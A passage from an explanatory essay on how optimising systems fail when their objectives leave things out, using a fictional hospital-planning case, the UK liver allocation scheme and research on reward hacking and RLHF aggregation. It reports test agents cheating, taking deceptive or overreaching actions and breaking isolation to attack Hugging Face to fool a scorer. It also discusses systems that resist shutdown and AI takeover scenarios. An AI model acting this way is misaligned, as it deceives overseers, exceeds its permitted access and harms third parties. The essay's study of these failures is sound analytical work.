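Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, replied in a comment on the post that an AI might need to care about people only very slightly to spare them. He guesses that killing everyone would give an AI only between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more resources. He thinks keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion, but by something closer to a month than a year. He does not find this very comforting, because he still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. In an exchange collected in *What are the best arguments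 for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, he says he is not objecting to the claim that concern for others "doesn't come for free".

In the second worked example, the optimiser maximises *a* + *b* + *w*(*c* + *d*), where *w* is a small weight on the attributes it previously ignored. At the optimum, each attribute gets resources in proportion to its weight. If *w* is one hundredth, *c* and *d* settle at about −3.9. If it is one billionth, they settle at about −20, however low the floor. So even a tiny weight stops *c* and *d* from falling without limit, but at one billionth, people would have to live on about a billionth of the resources. Christiano assumes that a billionth of a vast amount would be plenty.

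In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt gives reasons why an AI that seized power might spare people and reasons why it might kill them. It might care about people a little, or expect other powerful parties to reward it for sparing them. But killing many people might make the takeover easier, or the AI might want to do something to people that would amount to killing them. A weak preference for doing so could outweigh an equally weak preference for leaving them alone.

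Others doubt the premise that AI would have alien preferences. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the AI company Mechanize, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares support it with an analogy to evolution rather than a theory that data could refute. Mechanize has a commercial interest in the matter, but the efficiency argument does leave this gap, because it starts with an AI that already has the wrong goals. The economist Robin Hanson's reply, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, notes that the values of ordinary human descendants will change too. If any departure from present values led to disaster, people would have to fear their own great-grandchildren. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that those descendants would at least still care about human beings.

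### Recent cases of AI systems pursuing a score

Existing systems provide some evidence about what happens when a score doesn't fully capture what its designers want. A system can get a high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose, which is called reward hacking. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The program learned to circle through the same three targets indefinitely and never finished the race.

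Joar Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 how hard it is to find a proxy for the true reward that a system cannot exploit. They call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour that raises the expected proxy can lower the expected true reward. They proved that when a system can choose among all possible ways of behaving, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every behaviour the same expected value. The theorem shows when harmful changes of this kind are possible, but not how often a system will find them or how much damage they would do.

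More recent systems often find it. METR (2026) reported cheating in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. METR put little weight on artificial demonstrations, so this finding mostly reflects what agents did in ordinary use and testing.

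The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal the solutions. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked.

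A fault in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible to complete as intended, so the agents looked for a way to fool the scorer. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway, which shows that knowing what the designers wanted was not enough to make them do it. The planners should therefore not assume that a system will protect the interests of long-stay patients just because it can describe those interests.

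A faked pass on a security test is worth nothing, whereas the recommendation website's extra advertising revenue is a real gain, even if getting it does too much harm. The agents' task was also to break into software, so an attack was an easier step for them than it would be for a system that plans hospitals. METR's account of the motive is based largely on what the agents wrote. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable.

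All of this counts against the hope that a capable system will use common sense to fill the gaps in its objective, but none of it is direct evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, and the July attack also seems to have been aimed at a score.

### Changing the proxy as conditions change

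Designers who cannot write down everything people value can still correct the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show which attributes to put in the proxy at each stage. They define the sensitivity of attribute *i* as

(∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*),

which is roughly how much utility people gain from spending a little more of the resources on it. They prove that if the proxy consists of the *J* most sensitive attributes, any small enough improvement in the proxy also improves total utility.

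On the recommendation website, the sensitivity of an attribute with value *s* is 1/(2*s*). At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement, 0.08 for diversity and 0.07 for wellbeing, so the designers were right to choose revenue and engagement as the proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. If they stop too late, with revenue and engagement at 7 and diversity and wellbeing at 1, they should switch the proxy to those last two.

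The guarantee assumes that the optimiser never wastes resources. Without this assumption, it might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe course would be to switch the optimiser off at once. The people in charge also have to know how sensitive the omitted attributes are. For that, they need at least rough measurements of attributes they left out because they were hard to measure.

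They must also react before the optimiser has gone too far. A website can change its ranking formula every week. A council could review the hospital plan every year, but closing an emergency department is too big a step to correct at the next review.

The optimiser must also let people change its objective. Soares points out that a system whose objective is a full cauldron has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Researchers had tried to design a system that would keep its suspend button working, but would not press the button itself or stop people from pressing it. He reported in 2017 that they had not found a way to meet all these conditions at once.

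A new proxy may also leave things out. In 2018, Facebook changed its news feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents in which Facebook staff warned that the change was rewarding angry and divisive posts.

### Penalising side effects

In the ideal version of this remedy, the optimiser has to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in a well-chosen proxy is a real gain. If the recommendation website had to keep diversity at 6 and wellbeing at 7, it could raise revenue and engagement only from 2 to about 2.7 each, and the total would rise from 17 to 18.5. This is safe, but the best total is 20, and reaching it requires some loss of diversity and wellbeing.

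Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that designers could reach the best total by regularly updating the proxy and holding fixed everything it leaves out. At each stage, the proxy would contain only the most and the least sensitive attributes. They acknowledge that both parts would be difficult to put into practice.

The main difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of the omitted attributes. Researchers have therefore tried to penalise change in general, by having the system maximise

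proxy − *λ* × impact,

where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested measuring impact by comparing the world as it is likely to be with the world as it would have been if the AI had never existed. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 to penalise a system for making situations harder to reach, so that breaking a vase counts for more than moving it.

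Measuring a system's impact against a world in which it does nothing can lead the system to undo its own useful work. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Once the agent has the reward, it can reduce its measured impact by putting the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. They avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

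A penalty on change in general is a problem for the hospitals because the council wants a large impact. The penalty applies to the 4,100 healthy years as well as to the disrupted patients. If *λ* is high, the city keeps its present arrangement, and if it is low, patients are still moved between sites. Someone could design a measure that counts moves heavily and lives saved lightly, but only if they knew in advance that the moves were the problem.

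### Choosing at random from good ordinary plans

The last remedy, quantilisation, limits how hard the system optimises. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in 2016. The system starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those people might take, each with its own probability. It ranks the actions by score, then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities the same.

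Suppose the city's planners could draw up 1,000 plans in their usual way. With *q* at 1%, the system would score them all and choose at random among the ten with the highest scores. The ranking makes no plan more than 1/*q*, or 100, times as likely to be chosen, so expected harm cannot exceed 100 times its ordinary level. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 has a hidden flaw that would be disastrous, the chance of choosing such a plan is at most 1 in 100. A system that always takes the highest-scoring plan has no such limit, because it will always choose a disastrous plan if that plan scores highest.

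Unlike a constraint, the cap applies to harms that nobody has thought of. But how well it protects people depends on the range of ordinary plans. If these plans already do a lot of harm, 100 times as much could be intolerable. If an AI system generates them by imitating the planners, the council also has to know that the imitation is accurate. A smaller *q* allows higher scores but weakens the cap, and at one in 10,000 it would give no protection in the example.

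Repeated use can weaken the cap as well. Some harm comes only from a particular series of choices, such as closing one emergency department this year and its nearest neighbour the next. If the system makes ten choices with *q* at 10%, each can make the harmful option ten times as likely, so the harmful series could become ten billion times as likely. The council could have the system quantilise complete ten-year plans instead, if it knew what an ordinary ten-year plan looked like.

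The method's greatest drawback is that it gives up some solutions. A plan with both the ring-road stroke unit and the split maternity care would almost never appear among the planners' 1,000 plans. The council would probably get something close to the planners' best, at 2,600 healthy years, and would miss most of the extra 1,500 healthy years that made the company's plan attractive.

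## When a higher total comes at some people's expense

Suppose the company corrects its objective so that the simulation counts families' journeys and continuity of care. The revised plan leaves the long-stay patients where they are, but it still closes the southern emergency department. Although the objective now includes everyone, the 4,400 healthy years that the rest of the city gains each year outweigh the 300 that the south loses.

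### Rules for combining people's wellbeing

A social welfare function is a rule that turns the wellbeing of many people into one number, so that someone can rank outcomes. Writing *u*₁ to *u*ₙ for the wellbeing of *n* people, these are the best-known rules:

- The *utilitarian sum* adds the numbers: *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ.
- *Nash welfare* multiplies them: *u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*ₙ. The mathematician John Nash used a product of this kind in his theory of bargaining.
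- *Maximin* takes the lowest number and ignores the rest.
- A *generalised Gini* function lines people up from worst off to best off and adds their wellbeing using weights that never rise along the line, so that *w*₁ ≥ *w*₂ ≥ … ≥ *w*ₙ.

Outcome X gives three people 10 units each. Outcome Y gives two of them 19 and the third 1.

| Rule | X (10, 10, 10) | Y (19, 19, 1) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
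| Utilitarian sum | 30 | 39 | Y |
| Nash welfare | 1,000 | 361 | X |
| Maximin | 10 | 1 | X |
| Generalised Gini, weights 3, 2, 1 | 60 | 60 | neither |
| Generalised Gini, weights 5, 3, 1 | 90 | 81 | X |

Moving from X to Y takes 9 units from one person and gives 9 to each of the other two. A generalised Gini function therefore ranks X above Y only if the worst-off person's weight is greater than the other two weights combined.

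The sum, Nash welfare and maximin all belong to one family, called alpha-fairness. Network engineers use it to share out bandwidth, and the economist Anthony Atkinson built a measure of inequality on the same formula in 1970. For a chosen number α ≥ 0, other than 1, the score is

the sum over all people of *u*^(1−α) / (1 − α).

At α = 0, the formula is the plain sum. At α = 1, it becomes the sum of the logarithms of *u*, which ranks outcomes exactly as Nash welfare does, and as α grows it approaches maximin. X and Y tie near α = 0.58, where 3 × 10^(1−α) = 2 × 19^(1−α) + 1. Y scores higher at α = 0.5 (19.44 to 18.97), and X scores higher at α = 0.6 (18.84 to 18.74).

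Under this formula, a small gain to someone at level *u* counts in proportion to *u*^(−α). At the switching point, an extra unit for a person at 1 counts about 3.8 times as much as one for a person at 10, compared with ten times as much under Nash welfare. No one can determine mathematically which ratio is right, and a developer who sets α to 0.5 instead of 0.6 has decided against the third person, perhaps without noticing.

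The rules also require different information. Using the sum requires comparing the size of one person's gain with another's. Maximin requires comparing people's levels of wellbeing to identify who is worst off. Nash welfare requires only a zero point for each person, because doubling one person's scale doubles the score of every outcome and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Whether Y sacrifices anyone depends on the baseline. Compared with X, Y raises the total by making the third person worse off. But if Y is already in place, moving to X takes 9 units from each of the other two people. The southern residents count as losers because the plan is compared with today's hospitals. If the council had already agreed to close their emergency department for other reasons, the plan would take nothing further from them, but they would be no better off.

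### A few seconds each for a million people

Judging policies by the sum of everyone's wellbeing can justify ruining one person if enough others gain a little. Suppose a million and one people are all at 10, and a policy would reduce one of them to 1. The policy raises the sum if each of the others gains more than 0.000009 units. If 10 units represent a good year of life, a gain of that size is about 28 seconds.

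Nash welfare protected the third person against Y, but it gives little protection here. Under this rule, the policy is acceptable once the others gain about 73 seconds each. At α = 2, the required gain is still less than five minutes. A rule that seems protective in an example with three people may therefore offer very little protection in a city of two million. Nash welfare does rule out reducing anyone to exactly zero, because the product would then be zero, but that protection depends heavily on where someone sets the zero point.

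The policy would never be acceptable under maximin, but neither would doubling a million people's wellbeing if the worst-off person lost a thousandth of a unit.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon used a case like this to argue against adding up small benefits. A worker named Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match. Scanlon holds that the station must rescue him however many people are watching. Alastair Norcross had already argued against this kind of reasoning in 1997, pointing out that societies accept some deaths for the sake of small conveniences, for example when they allow faster driving. A possible answer is that drivers accept a small risk for their own benefit, whereas Jones gets nothing from the match. The southern residents are somewhere in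 between, because they might use the new stroke unit one day but know before the vote that they will be further from emergency care.

For the district's residents, how much each person loses matters more than the total. A loss of 300 years spread evenly over 60,000 people is less than two days each. The same total could also come from thirty people a year who each lose ten years because an ambulance arrived too late. Adding up the losses gives the same result in both cases, and so does any of the other rules if someone applies it to district averages.

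### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding up wellbeing. In one, a person chooses an outcome for society with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in it. Under Y, that person has a two in three chance of a wellbeing of 19 and a one in three chance of 1. The average is 13, which is higher than a certain 10. A person who maximises expected wellbeing would therefore choose Y, and would always choose the outcome with the highest average.

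His other argument, published in 1955, does not involve imagining oneself as other people. It assumes that individuals and society both rank gambles by expected value, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. A case with two people illustrates how much follows:

1. Outcome L gives Ann 1 and Ben 19, outcome R gives Ann 19 and Ben 1, and outcome E gives them 10 each.
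2. A coin toss between L and R gives each of them an expected 10, so both are indifferent between the toss and E.
3. Society must then be indifferent too, so the toss is worth exactly as much as E.
4. The toss is worth the average of L and R. If society is impartial between Ann and Ben, L and R are equally good, so each is worth as much as the toss.
5. Therefore L is exactly as good as E, even though Ann has 1 and Ben has 19.

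The view that only the total matters conflicts with Nash welfare, which is 19 for L and 100 for E. Harsanyi's general theorem yields a weighted sum, and the weights are equal only if we also assume that people's scales are comparable and that everyone counts the same.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond attacked the assumption that society should rank gambles by expected value. On that assumption, tossing a coin between L and R is no better than imposing L. But the toss gives Ann a fair chance, and many people think that makes it better. Harsanyi replied that the standards of rational choice that apply to individuals also apply to policymakers. Amartya Sen objected instead that the numbers in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles, and that it takes a further argument to show that they measure how well people's lives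 go.

### Rawls and the separateness of persons

A patient may reasonably accept a painful operation this year for better health next year, because the person who suffers also benefits. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians wrongly extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society. He wrote, "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." The third person in Y gets nothing in return for the 9 units lost, because the 18 units gained go to the other two.

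Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be, but he denied that they should treat every position as equally likely. He thought that, with so much at stake and no basis for assigning probabilities, they would guard against the worst outcome, a view economists often summarise as maximin. He applied it to a society's basic institutions and to goods such as income and opportunity, but not to the wellbeing each hospital plan produces.

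Harsanyi answered in 1975 with the example of someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the better job means flying, and the plane might crash. A person who always guarded against the worst outcome would have to stay in New York. This is a good reason not to use maximin for everyday decisions, but Rawls had not proposed it for those.

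Utilitarians can reply to the separateness objection that they do count persons separately, since each person's wellbeing enters the sum once and nobody's counts for more. This shows that they treat people equally, but not that a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another, which was Rawls's point. Nash welfare and most of the alpha family have the same weakness, because they too let gains to some people outweigh a loss to someone else, though the gains must be larger.

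### Nozick's utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked what utilitarians would say about a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more from other people's resources than they lose by giving them up. Suppose three individuals share 30 units of food. Two of them get 1 unit of wellbeing from each unit of food, and the third, the monster, gets 100. Total wellbeing is highest when the monster eats everything. Nash welfare gives each of them 10 units of food, because multiplying the monster's wellbeing by 100 does not change which division has the highest product of the three wellbeing levels. Maximin gives the monster about 0.15 units of food and the others nearly 15 each, so that all three are equally well off.

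The usual reply is that no such creature exists. People get less from each additional meal or pound, so sharing normally produces a higher total. Derek Parfit added in 1984 that nobody can really imagine a life millions of times better than ours, so our reaction to the example is poor evidence. Some philosophers now take the possibility more seriously. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider whether future computer minds could gain much more wellbeing than humans from the same resources.

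A utility monster, someone who gains far more from resources than anyone else, is more likely to appear in a council's data by mistake than to exist in reality. If the simulation overstates a hundredfold how much one group of patients gains from a hospital bed, an optimiser that maximises total benefit will give beds to that group until every patient in it has one.

### Who chooses the rule

Defenders of aggregation can point out that every public policy makes somebody worse off than some alternative would, so trade-offs between people are unavoidable. Today's hospitals also favour people who live near them. If closing the southern department is the only way for other residents to gain 4,400 healthy years of life annually, keeping it open deprives them of those years. On this view, what matters is who chooses the rule and whether the people who lose by it can see and contest it.

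Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed conditions of this kind for limits on health care in 1997. Those who decide must publish reasons that affected people could accept as relevant, allow appeals, revise decisions when new arguments arise, and have someone enforce these requirements. The conditions don't require anyone to understand why a plan works. The council can publish the rule "maximise total healthy years" and a table of winners and losers even if no one can explain the ring-road stroke unit.

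The southern residents cannot easily tell from an unexplained plan whether their loss was necessary. The council could have the company rerun the optimiser with the constraint that no district may lose. If the best plan then gained 3,800 healthy years instead of 4,100, protecting the south would mean 300 fewer healthy years for the city annually, and councillors could argue about whether that was worth it. If it gained 4,050, closing the department would be very hard to defend.

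A fair procedure also has limits, because a majority can hear an appeal politely and still vote to take something from a small district every year. Rawls would add that some losses are unjust no matter how people came to bear them.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The council might hope to avoid choosing a formula by having residents rank the plans. Majority votes can go round in circles. If one resident ranks three plans A, B, C, another B, C, A and the last C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no voting rule solves this problem in general. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking and also satisfy all of these conditions:

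- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the matter.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use nothing but people's rankings of the options, so it does not prove, as people sometimes claim, that welfare cannot be meaningfully added up. If two people rank Y above X and one ranks X above Y, such a rule cannot take into account whether the third person would lose 9 units or a hundredth of one if Y were chosen. The sum and maximin escape the theorem because they use more information. Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough to escape it, since some comparison between people is also necessary. The theorem does imply that a city that refuses to compare one resident's losses with another's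 cannot get a fully satisfactory answer by counting preferences, but it does not show the council which welfare function is right, or that all are arbitrary.

### The UK's rule for allocating livers

Britain has used an explicit rule of this kind since 20 March 2018, when the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) began. Before then, livers from dead donors went to transplant centres by region, and within each centre to patients according to need. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the National Health Service (NHS) considered giving each liver to the sickest patient, to the patient likely to live longest after the transplant, or to the patient who would gain the most life from it. It chose the third option, which applies the utilitarian rule of maximising the total benefit to one liver at a time.

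The scheme measures this gain with the Transplant Benefit Score. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 paper on the scheme's methods by NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs it, defines the score as estimated five-year survival after a transplant from a given donor minus estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Each estimate comes from a statistical model of past patients, and together they use 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. When a liver from a brain-dead donor becomes available, a computer scores the compatible adults on the list, and the highest scorer gets the first offer. Different rules apply to children, emergency cases, and livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

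In practice, the score behaves like a count of days lived within five years (about 1,826 days), although some descriptions make it sound like a difference in the chance of being alive after five years. When researchers applied the score to 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, the median prediction for life after a transplant was 1,599 days for patients aged 60 or over and 1,573 for those aged 25 to 49. Without a transplant, the medians were 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger group. The median score was therefore nearly twice as high for the older patients, at 1,317 compared with 706.

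The five-year limit leaves out most of what a young patient stands to gain. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and forty with one, while a 65-year-old would live six months without one and twelve years with one. Over their whole lives, the younger patient gains 37 years and the older 11.5. Within five years, the younger gains 2 and the older 4.5, so the older patient gets the liver. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose five years because they had no data beyond that. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the half of the score that measures survival after a transplant is nearly the same for most people. The score was meant to measure benefit, but it therefore mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a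 new liver.

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, the health service's own evaluation by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, found that significantly fewer people died waiting in the scheme's first two years than before. Patients also survived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplant did not worsen. Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which compares yearly groups of patients up to 2024, found that between 6% and 12% of patients in the groups since 2018 died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the country switched from regional to national sharing of livers when the scheme began, which may account for part of the early improvement.

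Some of the overall gain came from longer waits for younger patients. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that they waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The website agediscrimination.info puts the gap before the scheme at about 40 days, so the scheme widened an existing difference. A liver specialist in Birmingham told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were, though the Edinburgh figures suggest that this was very difficult rather than impossible. Many younger patients had to be extremely ill before an offer became likely, while some older patients could reach the same score with disease too mild to qualify for the list.

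The scheme's supporters can argue that it should work this way. A patient who can survive two more years may get a later liver, while one with nine months may not. Death rates on the list also became more equal across ages. But waiting harms people in ways that a count of deaths and days does not measure. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, includes accounts from people who lost careers, could not sleep, or planned their own deaths while they waited.

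The case is therefore a poor example of sacrificing a minority for the sake of a purely utilitarian total. The scheme counted everybody, but only part of what some people could gain. If the designers had added up whole lifetimes, younger patients would probably have done well and older ones would have had grounds to complain.

### Cancer patients and a published formula

The score treated patients with liver cancer even more strangely. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease. The score then predicted that these patients would survive longer without a transplant, so their chance of an offer fell. For the first three years of the scheme, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic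 liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

The designers had fitted separate survival models to patients with and without cancer. The original cancer model used records of only 660 people, few of whom were still waiting after two years, so it had little data for the rest of the five-year window. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that these patients may also have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look sensible on its own, and the absurd result appeared only when someone compared their predictions for the same patient. A reader who replied to their essay defends part of the pattern, citing doctors who say that young cancer patients often have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. That may justify giving some of them lower priority, but it doesn't justify predicting that cancer prolongs life.

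This happened in a system that people could understand. The models are ordinary regressions, and the health service published their estimates in its methods paper. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected through official channels that a five-year limit would understate what younger patients gain, but the effect went uncorrected. When the health service tested revisions, its main outcomes were deaths broken down by disease, the share of offers going to cancer patients, and total years of life, none of which would have shown how the scheme affected people of different ages.

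A published formula can also still be unclear. The patient organisations wrote in 2025 that the weight given to each factor was still "not clear". Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient whose case the *Financial Times* investigated, found out by accident that the score existed. Staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand it. Her own doctors knew little about it, and she had no way to appeal. She learned how it treated younger people by using an online calculator built by a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, which did not require her to follow the mathematics.

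NHS Blood and Transplant answered the criticism by saying that difficult decisions have to be made and that the system saves lives. It had already updated the estimates on 4 October 2022, mainly because of the cancer problem, but kept the five-year limit. It then held a wider review. *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's reply to the draft report in September 2025, describes recommendations to adopt a simpler score based on need (including quality of life), stop using age as an unadjusted factor, and introduce an appeals process. The charity also complains that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and named two people to lead its implementation. One of them, Ian Rowe, had co-written the critical paper on cancer patients.

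A score based on need would be a different social welfare function, not a better estimate of the old one, and it would change who gains and who loses. People who lose out under one set of priorities can succeed in getting them changed. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 2 December the same body announced that children would get much higher priority for adult donor hearts, after doctors and families protested that children waited five times longer than adults.

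### What pooled ratings do to a minority

The liver scheme's designers at least wrote down what they were maximising, whereas many AI systems learn from examples how much weight to give different people's interests, and nobody records those weights. For language models, developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

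The standard method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the answers' rewards, *r*(A) − *r*(B). If 60% of raters prefer A, the estimated difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A language model that only maximises reward then gives answer A every time, so the other 40% of raters never get the answer they wanted. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the model's starting behaviour. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, a strong penalty can match the raters' 60 to 40 split, but a penalty one tenth as strong makes the split 98 to 2. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues (2024) call this preference collapse.

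Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Two of the three people in the earlier example prefer Y, so Y wins when their ratings are pooled, and it would win by the same margin even if the third person lost everything.

When there are more than two possible answers, a minority can also win by accident. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that pooling comparisons from raters who want different things amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. Most prefer A to B, but B comes first overall, because A beats each rival 55% of the time, while B beats A 45% of the time and always beats C. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have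 won. Arrow's conditions forbid this kind of dependence on other options, and raters would have no way of knowing that it had decided the result.

Developers can instead train a language model to satisfy the worst-served group. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) did this by learning a separate reward model for each group of raters. In their tests, the method raised the success rate for minority groups by more than 33% without making the majority worse off. In many disputes, though, one group can gain only if another loses. The method also protects only the groups it can tell apart.

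### How language models trade lives

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure the weights that models had acquired. They made each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of deaths in different countries. They then gave each outcome the utility that best predicted the model's choices. Larger models chose more consistently, with fewer circles like the one in the voting example. The researchers used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

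Nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen these rates, and critics doubt that GPT-4o had any stable rates to discover. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in the format of questions greatly altered models' apparent cultural preferences. Using the exchange-rate experiment as a case study, they argued that forcing the model to choose had helped produce the result, which changed when the model could give a neutral answer. A defender of the original study could reply that a neutral answer may conceal a leaning, and that a system which allocates ambulances cannot answer "neither". But such a system would be choosing between real patients with many known differences, whereas the experiment asked GPT-4o to choose between two bare sentences about nationality.

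Other experiments also found that choices depended on wording. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave several language models and a sample of Americans the same moral dilemmas. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so they gave opposite advice when the researchers reworded a question to reverse what "no" meant. People did not show this bias. The models also preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did, even when acting would save more lives. The researchers traced both tendencies to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

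People also can't reliably learn how a model weighs different people's interests by asking for its reasons. Keenan Samway and colleagues (2025) gave models more than 600 versions of the trolley problem, in which saving some people means letting others die. The models tended to appeal to duties when they reasoned before choosing, but appealed more to the best overall outcome when they explained a choice afterwards.

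These experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may behave differently. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because a model can have consistent preferences under one fixed form of question and different ones under another. If the company's system relied on a language model to compare the southern residents' losses with other people's gains, the council could measure the weights the model applied. It would have to test the model with the exact wording the system used, and repeat the test whenever the company changed the wording or the model.

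## Whether an optimum stays good once people respond to it

Suppose the council agrees on how to weigh the southern residents' losses, and the company produces the plan that scores highest under that rule. The score is based on the city as it was when the company built its simulation. Once the plan takes effect, patients will choose different hospitals and some midwives will look for other jobs, so within a few years the simulation will no longer match the city.

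A situation is stable if it tends to return to its course after a disturbance, and people's reactions to the solution itself count as disturbances. A solution is adaptable if people can revise it, or its objective, when facts or aims change. An optimum need not provide either stability or adaptability, because it only has to beat the other feasible options under the given conditions. The best plan for the hospital with four empty wards was two surgical wards and two general ones, which used every ward and every surgeon. If one surgical team resigns, the hospital cannot carry out that plan. A plan with one surgical ward and three general ones scores 9 instead of 10, but it could go ahead unchanged.

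The score may also ignore how hard a plan is to reverse. Closing the southern emergency department and selling the building may score slightly higher than closing it and keeping the building empty, but a council that has sold the building cannot easily reverse the decision. A stable outcome can still be a bad one, as when a bridge jams every morning whatever the police try.

### The Lucas critique

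In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments could not rely on models fitted to past behaviour to predict the effects of a new policy. People form their habits and expectations under the existing policy, and may change them when the policy changes.

The best-known example is inflation. Several decades of records showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could create jobs by accepting higher inflation. But the pattern depended partly on workers and firms not expecting the inflation. If a government raised inflation deliberately, workers and firms would allow for it when they agreed wages, and the extra jobs would disappear. In the 1970s, many countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

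The company's simulation has the same weakness. Suppose the city's records show that, with a hospital ten minutes away, 80 of every 100 southern residents with chest pain reach it within two hours. If the hospital is forty minutes away, some will wait until morning to see whether the pain passes. A simulation that relies on the old records could then predict every travel time correctly and still underestimate the deaths.

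Lucas's remedy was to model what a policy does not change, such as people's wants and the limits on what they can do, and to predict their response from that. This is hard because wants may change too. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, goes too far in claiming that calculations from social data give true predictions only if the future is exactly like the past. A hospital can predict next month's births quite well from this month's pregnancies. His example of predictive policing is more persuasive. Police forces bought software that forecast where crimes would happen, and in some cases fewer than one in a hundred of its predictions were right.

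### Models that change their own data

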